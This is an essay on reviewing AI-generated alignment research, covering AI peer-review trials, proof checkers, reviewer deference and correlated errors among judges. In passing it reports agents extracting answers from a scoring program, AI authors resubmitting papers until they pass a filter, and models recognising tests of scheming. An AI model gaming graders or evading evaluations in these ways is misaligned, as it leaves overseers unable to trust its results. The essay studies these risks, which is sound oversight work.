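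The AAAI conference tried AI-written reviews on a much larger scale in 2025, when it gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

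The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its overall story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then wrote a review, criticised its own draft, and revised it. The review contained no score or recommendation, so people still made every decision.

Biswas and colleagues tested the system by having a language model insert 783 flaws into copies of published papers, one per copy. The full system identified 64% of the flaws, compared with 43% for a model given a single instruction to review the paper. The full system caught 76% of errors in correctness and 75% of those in the experiments, but only 45% of flaws in significance, such as how a paper is positioned relative to earlier work.

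The stage that focused on significance had found 53% of those flaws, but the final review omitted some of them. Shortening a tool's report to save the reviewer time can therefore remove a point the reviewer needed.

The 64% can't be compared with the 24% of major errors that untrained BMJ reviewers found, because the tests were too different. The BMJ reviewers may have stopped after finding two or three of the nine errors. In the AAAI benchmark, a language model both wrote the flaws and judged whether the reviews had caught them. Nobody gave the altered papers to human reviewers, and the benchmark doesn't count false alarms.

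The conference also surveyed its participants, who submitted 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors. They rated the AI reviews lower on the other three, finding that they contained more technical errors, more unhelpful suggestions, and more undue emphasis on minor issues. The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from AI.

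Among reviewers and the more senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI was bad at judging novelty, significance and impact.

Novelty matters less to an alignment reviewer who only has to decide whether a result is sound. But the same weakness could affect the more important judgement of whether an experiment provides any evidence on the question that prompted it. An AI reviewer might check every calculation in the hypothetical sycophancy study and fail to notice that the user was wrong in every question.

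### Are AI reviews better than expert ones?

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a combined measure, an agent using GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, and each paper's best-rated human reviewer scored 48.2%.

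The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine, so some of the AI's advantage may come from having to choose its best points. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers. They tended to misunderstand the methods of a particular subfield, lose track of information spread across several files, and exaggerate small problems.

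About a quarter of the AI's criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made. That is a good reason to add an AI reviewer to a human one, but a weaker reason to add several, because different AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for different human reviewers.

Later in 2026, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI with unusually good human reviewers. It used 134 reviews of 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays experts well to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. Of the authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same papers, and in one version of the experiment it received exactly the same instructions as the human reviewers.

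In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 judged the AI review better than the human one for every paper, without knowing which was which. The advantage remained when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, which suggests that it was not simply due to a bias towards AI writing. Three former journal editors also preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones, and no invented sources.

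At first the AI judge saw only the two reviews. When King and Worthington later gave it the paper as well, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

This is strong evidence that AI can now give authors better advice than most human reviewers. It is weaker evidence of how well AI catches unsound research. The Harvard service asks its reviewers to help the author improve the draft, and not to concentrate on whether the paper meets a given standard. King and Worthington planted no errors, so a review could win by making ten useful suggestions and still miss the flaw that invalidated the paper. They also didn't measure whether following the advice improved the papers.

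Other recent comparisons of human and AI reviews had conflicting results. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 *BMJ Open* articles, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In another comparison, which covered 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

Alignment researchers could settle the question for their own field by adding two conditions to a test with planted flaws. In one, people would review each output with an AI report, and in the other, the AI would review the outputs alone. The comparison would show whether people and the AI each catch flaws that the other misses.

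### Advice that reviewers can ignore

An AI review helps only if it changes a reviewer's mind when the reviewer is wrong. At AAAI, 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who answered the question said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. Some of those who didn't change their evaluation had presumably found the same problems themselves. Others may have ignored a real error because it was buried in a long list of small complaints.

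The ICLR conference tested a more modest kind of help in a randomised trial of about 45,000 reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that privately suggested improvements to a reviewer's draft, which the reviewer could ignore. It suggested making vague criticisms more specific, pointed out where the submission had already answered a question, and flagged rude remarks.

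Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Two researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 times. The reviewers in these cases had adopted most of the suggestions, so the average improvement was probably smaller.

The feedback made no significant difference to which papers the conference accepted. Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to improve the criticisms a reviewer had already made, and it did not add new ones. It also rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because it had to quote a passage proving the reviewer wrong. Clearer reviews are easier for authors to act on, but the feedback would not have helped a reviewer find a fatal flaw they had missed.

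### Reviewers who defer to the tool

Relying too much on a tool can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of unsound outputs and a tool misses 40%. If the reviewer reads the output first and then checks the tool's report, and their mistakes are independent, only 8% get past both. If the reviewer trusts the tool and accepts whatever it passes, 40% get through, twice as many as with no tool.

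Some evidence suggests that reviewers already hand over part of the work to AI. According to the newsletter Scalene, nearly 40% of reviews at the journal *Organization Science* now contain some text that a detector attributes to AI. Reviews that are 30–70% AI text are the fastest-growing group. A detector can't show whether the reviewer formed an opinion and asked AI to write it up, or asked AI for the opinion.

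Studies of people working with AI reach different results depending on what they measure. In an experiment presented at the Peer Review Congress, reviews that people wrote with AI help received the highest quality scores. But in the Institute for Replication's experiment, people with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as people without it. A well-written review can score highly for quality even if the reviewer read the paper less carefully. Both experiments used models that are now old.

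The Alignment Journal plans to let its reviewers see an AI report only after they have submitted their own. This stops the AI's opinion from influencing the first reading. It also lets editors see which errors the reviewer found alone, which the AI added, and whether the reviewer's reports become less thorough over time. But this arrangement doesn't save the reviewer any time, because they still have to read the whole paper.

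The journal's organisers think language models are good at finding low-level mistakes that an expert can quickly check, but still limited on questions that require understanding a long document as a whole. They therefore plan to give editors a list of checkable problems before a paper goes to reviewers. If the list proves reliable, the system could later return flawed papers to their authors automatically, although authors could overrule it.

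### Authors who learn to pass

People can also fool these tools on purpose. Ananya (2026) describes the problem for science in general in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, and King and Worthington list vulnerability to manipulation among the known worries about AI reviewers. An independent reading by a human reviewer gives some protection, because a trick that works on a language model may look odd or irrelevant to a person.

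An additional problem in alignment research is that the author may be an AI that can revise and resubmit a paper thousands of times. Repeated attempts can get an unsound paper past a filter even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose such a paper has a 40% chance of passing, and after each rejection the AI revises it without fixing the flaw, giving it a new 40% chance. Within five attempts, 92% of such papers will pass, and the filter's T will fall from 60% to 8%.

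This is a problem for one policy that King and Worthington discuss. Journals could publish an official prompt for AI review, and authors would submit the resulting review with their paper, along with a letter explaining any disagreements. Human authors would probably correct many real mistakes this way. An automated researcher would correct them too, but it would keep any mistakes the official reviewer couldn't detect.

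Turner describes a partial remedy in which the editor runs a second AI review with a prompt that authors never see. A company could do the same and let each agent submit a paper only once or twice. At Anthropic, agents extracted the answers from a scoring program, which suggests that the limit would have to be strict.

### What a proof checker leaves to check

Tools can check a small part of research reliably enough that nobody has to repeat the check. In the formal language Lean, an author writes out a theorem and every step of its proof, and a program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. If the proof passes, reviewers can know the theorem is true without reading the argument.

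Human reviewers still need to read the theorem. Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the author meant. Suppose a paper claims that a training method doesn't change how many harmful requests a model refuses, and the author writes this as "refusals after training minus refusals before equals zero". Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 3 − 5 evaluates to 0, and the statement would be true even if refusals had fallen from five to three.

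One recent result shows which parts of a reviewer's work a checker would remove and which would remain. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes Algorithmist, an AI agent that designs algorithms and proves things about them. One of its tasks was to extract common phrases from people's text without revealing what any individual had written. Algorithmist designed a new method and proved that it protected privacy. On four datasets, the method's results were 5–84% more useful than the standard method's.

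Algorithmist wrote its proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and a panel of AI reviewers criticised it. Kulkarni notes that such review improves a proof but can't guarantee that it is correct, any more than human peer review can. Algorithmist also showed that a privacy proof published in 2020 was wrong by constructing a counterexample with three items. Since the theorem was false, nobody could have written a valid Lean proof of it, and an attempt would have failed at the faulty step.

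The proof of the new method concerns differential privacy, which has an exact definition. An algorithm satisfies it if, for any set of possible results,

probability with a person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers, and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, including one person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 10, it can make a result 22,000 times as likely, which is hardly any protection. Lean would accept a correct proof for either value. A reviewer has to decide whether ε is small enough, whether one person might appear in the data several times, and whether the program that people run matches the algorithm in the theorem.

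Answering these questions takes much less time than checking a long proof, and computer scientists can answer them because they spent years agreeing on what privacy should mean. A reviewer would have even less to check for the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859 and an Anthropic mathematician proved with Claude in 2026.

### How much alignment research could a checker cover?

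Most of alignment research has no counterpart to differential privacy. Honesty, sycophancy and good intentions in a language model have no accepted mathematical definitions. A researcher could define an honest model as one that gives the listed answer to every question on a test, and prove that a model meets the definition, but reviewers would learn no more from the proof than from the test score.

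Theoretical work on how rational agents behave is better suited to Lean because it already consists of theorems. Vanessa Kosoy's papers are an example, and their dense notation discouraged at least one willing reader. A checked proof would let that reader skip the derivation and concentrate on whether the assumptions describe any real AI. Lean would also suit some of the software around a model. For example, a company could try to prove that a program never executes an agent's command until a monitor has approved it, though not that the monitor makes good decisions.

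A proof checker such as Lean could also check the mathematical part of an argument from test results. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that its failure rate on such tests is below 0.1%. Lean can verify this calculation, but not whether the model would behave the same way when it had a real opportunity to do harm, which an overall safety assessment depends on.

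Nie and colleagues point out that translating research proofs into a formal language still takes a lot of work, even when the research is suited to it. Kulkarni adds that people often find formal proofs hard to read, so they still need a version in ordinary language to understand why a result is true. AI can increasingly do the translation, but it can mistranslate the theorem, so a careful reviewer would check the formal statement against the original claim without relying on the AI that translated it.

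### When does assistance become replacement?

A filter already replaces the reviewer for everything it discards. In the example with 1,000 outputs, it discards about 570, which nobody reads. This is fairly safe, because only two or three of them are sound and losing a sound result usually does less harm than accepting an error. But it is hard to check, because someone reading discarded outputs at random would need to read about 230, on average, to find one that the filter should have kept.

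A company places more serious trust in the tool when it accepts research because the tool has passed it. This can happen without anyone deciding that it should. A reviewer may still sign every report but spend five minutes on each, because the tool has been right the last hundred times. The company could check for this by occasionally planting a flaw that it knows the tool will miss. If reviewers catch such flaws less often after seeing a clean report from the tool than without one, they have begun to defer to it.

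Some researchers would openly hand the decision to an AI. The Alignment Journal's organisers discuss a proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu in which authors and reviewers argue their cases to an AI arbitrator instead of trying to persuade each other. The reasoning, similar to that behind OSVerify, is that writing a paper is harder than reviewing it, and reviewing it is harder than deciding who is right once both sides have made their arguments, so a weaker AI might be good enough to arbitrate. It would still depend on a reviewer to raise the right objection.

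Replacing human reviewers with AI can change which papers are accepted, even when the judges stay the same. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues of 1,404 conference submissions. Nine AI systems decided whether to accept each paper after reading its reviews. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 5.8% of submissions when they read the human reviews, and on 11.2% when they read AI reviews. Human committees often disagree, so the conference may have been wrong in some of these cases.

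Once a tool makes the decision, the company needs evidence about the tool rather than about each paper. It must know how often the tool fails on that kind of research, and whether the AI that wrote the research has had a chance to learn the tool's weaknesses. For mathematics, Lean's long record and simple checking program make a good case for trusting it. For open-ended alignment research, the company would need the same scarce experts to check a large sample of the tool's decisions.

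### Which quantities the tools change

In the break-even model, a filter reduces how many unsound outputs reach the reviewer. It multiplies the break-even odds by (1 − T) / (1 − R), if we ignore the small amount of resources needed to run it. If T is 60% and R is 5%, the odds fall to 42% of their previous value, which saves 1.25 steps of capability whatever the stakes.

This assumes that the filter is equally good at removing errors reviewers would miss and errors they would catch. In the worst case, it removes only errors that reviewers would have caught, so it saves reading time but prevents no harm.

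The table compares these two cases with two other ways of using a tool with the same T and R. In one, the reviewer reads everything, then sees the AI's report and correctly judges each objection with little extra effort. In the other, the company accepts whatever the tool passes.

| Use of the tool | Break-even p, high stakes | Steps saved | Break-even p, low stakes | Steps saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
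| No tool | 35% | – | 7.6% | – |
| Filter that also removes errors reviewers would miss | 18% | 1.25 | 3.4% | 1.25 |
| Filter that removes only errors reviewers would catch | 34% | 0.03 | 4.7% | 0.73 |
| AI report after the reviewer's own | 20% | 1.10 | 6.4% | 0.27 |
| Tool alone, with no reviewer | 46% | −0.67 | 4.0% | 0.97 |

The company could let the tool decide on low-stakes work and gain almost a full step, but doing the same on high-stakes work would make the AI less useful than it is with human review alone. For high-stakes work, it is better for the reviewer to read the work independently before seeing the tool's report, even though this saves the reviewer no time.

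Proof checkers lower the review effort, C, and the false acceptance rate, f. If reading a formal statement takes 1 unit of effort and reviewers miss a mismatch with the intended claim 5% of the time, the break-even point for high-stakes work falls from 35% to 11%, saving about two steps. These gains apply only to results that somebody can state formally.

Tools can also raise p if automated researchers use them to correct mistakes before submitting. The reviewer then sees a larger share of sound work, but the remaining errors will be ones the tool couldn't find. A company that gives its tool to these researchers should therefore measure f again, using flaws that the tool has already missed.

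## Which errors would more reviewing still miss?

A second reviewer can catch a mistake that the first missed through haste or bad luck, but adding reviewers doesn't help with a mistake that everyone in the field would miss. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued that such mistakes are likely to be more common in AI-generated alignment research than in human research.

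They consider a plan in which each generation of AI does much of the research needed to show that the next is safe. They set aside the possibilities that an AI might sabotage that research or that nobody might find a way to align the next system. They worry that even an AI with no hidden aims could produce convincing research that contains serious errors.

Five reasons have been proposed why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones. Developers train AI to win people's approval, AI makes mistakes that people don't expect, and it produces far more research than people do. Its arguments may also become too difficult to follow. Finally, because a few similar models do so much of the work, many studies can be wrong in the same way.

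### Training for approval

If raters like some of an AI's answers for a bad reason, training on their ratings produces more answers of that kind. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens with answers that endorse a user's mistaken belief. To a first approximation, training makes these answers more common if they already score higher on average than answers that correct the user, even if the gap is small.

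*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured a similar effect. After a model was trained on ratings, more than 80% of its answers received a perfect score, but it also used misleading language more often. On political questions, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8%, and true but misleading statements rose by 4.1%.

Adding reviewers would do little to correct a bias that most reviewers share. Suppose reviewers tend to prefer papers with confident conclusions. Averaging 50 reviewers' scores reduces the effect of individual quirks but not of the shared preference, so a developer who trains the AI on the average teaches it even more reliably to sound confident. Reviewers whose verdicts never enter training would be more useful, because the AI has less opportunity to learn what they miss.

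Human researchers also want approval, from journals and employers. Bowkis and colleagues' claim is only that AI research is under more of this pressure.

### Mistakes that people wouldn't make

An AI might save a test for scheming (pursuing hidden goals) in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model taking the test can see the file's name, it can tell what the researchers are looking for. Bowkis and colleagues use this example because a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

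Extra reviewers help here, especially if they have different backgrounds, because only one of them has to notice the name. Then a program can check every later study for the same mistake. Other leaks are harder to see. Models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from clues that people overlook, so the wording of a test could reveal its purpose even if every reviewer thought it was fine. Researchers would need to experiment on the model to find out whether it does.

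### More research than anyone can follow

More reviewers would help most with the volume of research, since twice as many people can read about twice as many papers. But the number of possible connections between papers grows much faster than the number of papers. Ten papers form 45 pairs, and 1,000 form almost 500,000. If a company divided 1,000 papers among 100 reviewers, all of them might miss that two papers rely on the same faulty dataset.

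If an argument is too difficult for any human expert, adding experts won't help find its errors. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm people long before arguments become that difficult. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

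Bodkin and colleagues propose regular audits of whether staff understand the work they are responsible for. An independent auditor would choose an experiment or a change to a training method, and the people in charge would have to explain it without help from AI. They would not have to explain the model's internals beyond what the field understands. If they failed, that work would stop until they could.

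Having an auditor check that staff can explain their company's research would discourage the company from producing more than its staff can understand. The check would be less likely to catch a false assumption that everyone shares, because staff could explain the work perfectly and the auditor might believe the assumption too.

### Ten studies and one assumption

The last reason Bowkis and colleagues give is that some errors affect many studies at once. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI is not scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

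Suppose a company initially thinks a new model is as likely to be misaligned as aligned. It runs ten studies, and the model passes them all. Each study assumes something that has a 20% chance of being false, such as that the model can't tell a test from real use. If the assumption is true, a misaligned model has a 30% chance of passing. If it is false, a misaligned model always passes. An aligned model passes either way. The chance that a misaligned model passes one study is

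0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44

If the ten studies rely on ten unrelated assumptions, a misaligned model passes all of them with probability 0.44^10, or about 0.00027. Since the company started from even odds, the chance that a model that passes all ten is misaligned is about 1 in 3,700 (0.00027 / 1.00027).

If all ten rely on the same assumption, a misaligned model passes them all with probability

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3^10 ≈ 0.2

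and the chance that the model is misaligned is 0.2 / 1.2, or 1 in 6. An overall safety assessment that treated these studies as independent would understate the risk by a factor of about 600.

| Studies passed | Chance of misalignment, separate assumptions | Chance of misalignment, one shared assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 18% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 17% |
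| 100 | almost zero | 17% |

A reviewer could read any one of the ten studies and correctly conclude that it was well designed and honestly reported. The error arises when somebody combines them. Ninety more studies of the same kind would leave the risk at 17%, but one study with an unrelated assumption would reduce it to 8%. Research that cut the chance of the shared assumption being false from 20% to 5% would reduce the risk to 5%. So reviewers may do more good by listing what the studies have in common than by checking each one again.

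Some shared assumptions are easy to list, such as those that come from using the same technique for reading a model's internals. Others come from the AI that did the research, or from biases that the human reviewers share. The extent to which studies share errors can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had ruled this out would fail at once. Banks missed a similar change before the 2008 financial crisis, when they estimated how often mortgages would default together using data from years in which house prices had mostly risen.

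Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, a method from safety engineering, to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. A network can only include the dependencies somebody has thought of.

Companies can also ask AI for more varied research. Chen and colleagues' agents usually converged on similar methods, but in two further runs, on sycophancy and power-seeking, another model rejected any idea that wasn't new enough. The winning methods became more original and scored at least as well on the main benchmarks. But in open-ended audits, the new methods did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy.

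### Reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of unsound outputs, three-quarters of them because of flaws that every reviewer in the field would miss and the rest through bad luck. Adding a second reviewer whose errors were unrelated would reduce the share missed to 4%. If the second reviewer has the same blind spot, the share falls only to 15.3%, and a third such reviewer lowers it to 15.0%. In the break-even model, adding the second reviewer lowers the break-even point for high-stakes work from 35% to 34% if the blind spot is shared, compared with 16% if the errors are unrelated.

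Nobody seems to have measured how far alignment reviewers share blind spots, but researchers have measured it for AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

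effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. With r at 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some questions were ambiguous, so some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable.

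Kohli also estimated that the answers of ten people were worth four to six independent votes, which suggests that people's errors overlap less. That is a reason to keep people in the process. But alignment reviewers have often read the same papers and learned from the same colleagues, so their errors may overlap more than those of the people in Kohli's data.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies hardly helped, because their errors were about as correlated as those of three Google models.

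Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best models alone. A less similar reviewer is only worth adding if it is also reasonably good.

Majority votes can also overrule a correct objection. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. A company that lets four satisfied reviewers outvote a fifth may overrule the only one who saw the problem. It should investigate the objection, even though many lone objections will be mistaken.

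The most relevant evidence comes from *Tampered ML*, which also gave its pairs of original and flawed designs to AI judges. Three leading models all failed on 290 of 1,858 pairs. If their errors had been independent, their overall failure rates would have produced at most about 53 such cases. The difference is partly because some pairs were harder than others and some of the planted "flaws" were not real. But when people with graduate-level training checked 79 of the pairs that all three models had failed on, they confirmed an important flaw in 52.

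The models often chose the flawed design because it was more detailed, disclosed its procedure or followed common practice. These are usually signs of good research, so human reviewers could easily make the same mistake.

### How hard does the research have to be?

A year earlier, Carlsmith had argued more optimistically that the AI only has to match top human experts, who already judge each other's work at that level. If those experts couldn't recognise a good solution, people would have little hope of solving the problem without AI either.

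This is a good answer to the worry about arguments that nobody can follow, at least for the first AI systems that take over the research. It is weaker against the worry about shared assumptions, since ten ordinary papers by human experts could contain one. Carlsmith also acknowledges that researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose judgement the AI should match.

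Carlsmith's other main argument is that people can check experimental alignment research much as they check biology or physics. A false assumption often leads to a false prediction. If the ten studies assume that a model can't recognise a test, researchers can make the tests more realistic and see whether its behaviour changes, or look for signs of recognition in its internals. Either experiment could expose an error that careful readers of all ten papers had missed.

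Bowkis and colleagues agree that science corrects itself this way, but they worry that a company might act on an assessment before it is corrected. Carlsmith accepts that such an assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. These concessions narrow the disagreement. Experiments can test many of the assumptions researchers have identified, but people still have to decide which ones matter and whether any are missing.

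A company might also know that AI-generated research is unreliable and give it little weight. It would then avoid false confidence, but a thousand AI-written papers might influence it no more than a handful of human-written ones.

### Choosing and helping the judges

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that companies could improve human judgement by selecting and training reviewers more carefully, requiring AI agents to point out the most important decisions in a study, and organising reviewers' discussions. One way to organise them is the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. But Bowkis and colleagues think these measures are "likely to be insufficient" because human judgement is fundamentally limited.

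Selecting reviewers by their qualifications may not help much. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with both a graduate degree and a background in computer science or AI compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The test used ten pairs, though, and some may have been nearly equal in quality. More reviewers can also ease this kind of problem, since unrelated errors tend to cancel out.

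Telling reviewers what to look for seems more promising. The models in *Tampered ML* did much better when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. A real reviewer won't have that information, but could work through a list of common flaws one at a time, though this would produce more false alarms.

Structured discussion works best when people disagree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weaker AI judge consults two stronger AI experts, who either debate from fixed, opposing positions or work together to find the truth. The experiment includes only questions on which the experts initially disagree, so it can't show whether either method exposes a mistake both experts make from the start.

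Some methods break a difficult judgement into smaller, easier questions, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that someone must still combine the answers. In the example of the ten studies, ten teams could each correctly estimate a 44% chance that a misaligned model would pass their study. Multiplying their estimates would still give a misleadingly low chance, 1 in 3,700, that the model would pass all ten.

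### Condensing the research

As one remedy, Bowkis and colleagues propose replacing a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its lessons. One AI would write these studies, and a second AI would read only them and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would indicate that the studies capture the research better, so developers could use that accuracy to train the first AI.

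If reading a paper takes two days, 1,000 papers would take one person 2,000 working days, while ten condensed studies would take 20. Several experts could read all ten and look for connections between them. An AI could instead pick the ten most important existing papers, but people would have to trust its choice.

The prediction score measures whether the new studies match the old ones, not whether the old ones were right. If 1,000 papers share a false assumption, a condensation that keeps it could score perfectly. The condensation might even leave the assumption unstated, since a second AI that already makes the same assumption would not need to read it. Having a very different model make the predictions, or a person make some of them, might force the authors to spell out more. Nobody appears to have published a test of this method.

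### Testing people who don't know the answer

To test whether a review method works on questions that are hard to judge, researchers need a way to know the right answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that are easy for experts but hard for everyone else. Non-experts would try to answer them with help from a tool, a debate or additional reviewers, and researchers would check the answers against the experts'.

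Carlsmith describes a similar test in string theory, in which developers would keep recent results out of an AI's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce them with the AI's help. For subjects with fewer settled answers, Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and recruiting people who can't initially find them. This resembles the planted-error trials on peer reviewers, except that every participant starts out unable to find the error.

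Such a test could compare one non-expert with five, and five similar people with five from different fields. Researchers could then use Kohli's formula to estimate how many independent reviewers each group was equivalent to. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 questions, so the test could be practical if the questions were short.

The main limitation of a test that treats experts' answers as correct is that it can't reveal blind spots the experts may share. Researchers could partly get around this by choosing questions that experts once got wrong. They would give reviewers only the evidence available before an experiment overturned the accepted view, and see whether any number of reviewers, or any review method, would have raised doubts about that view.
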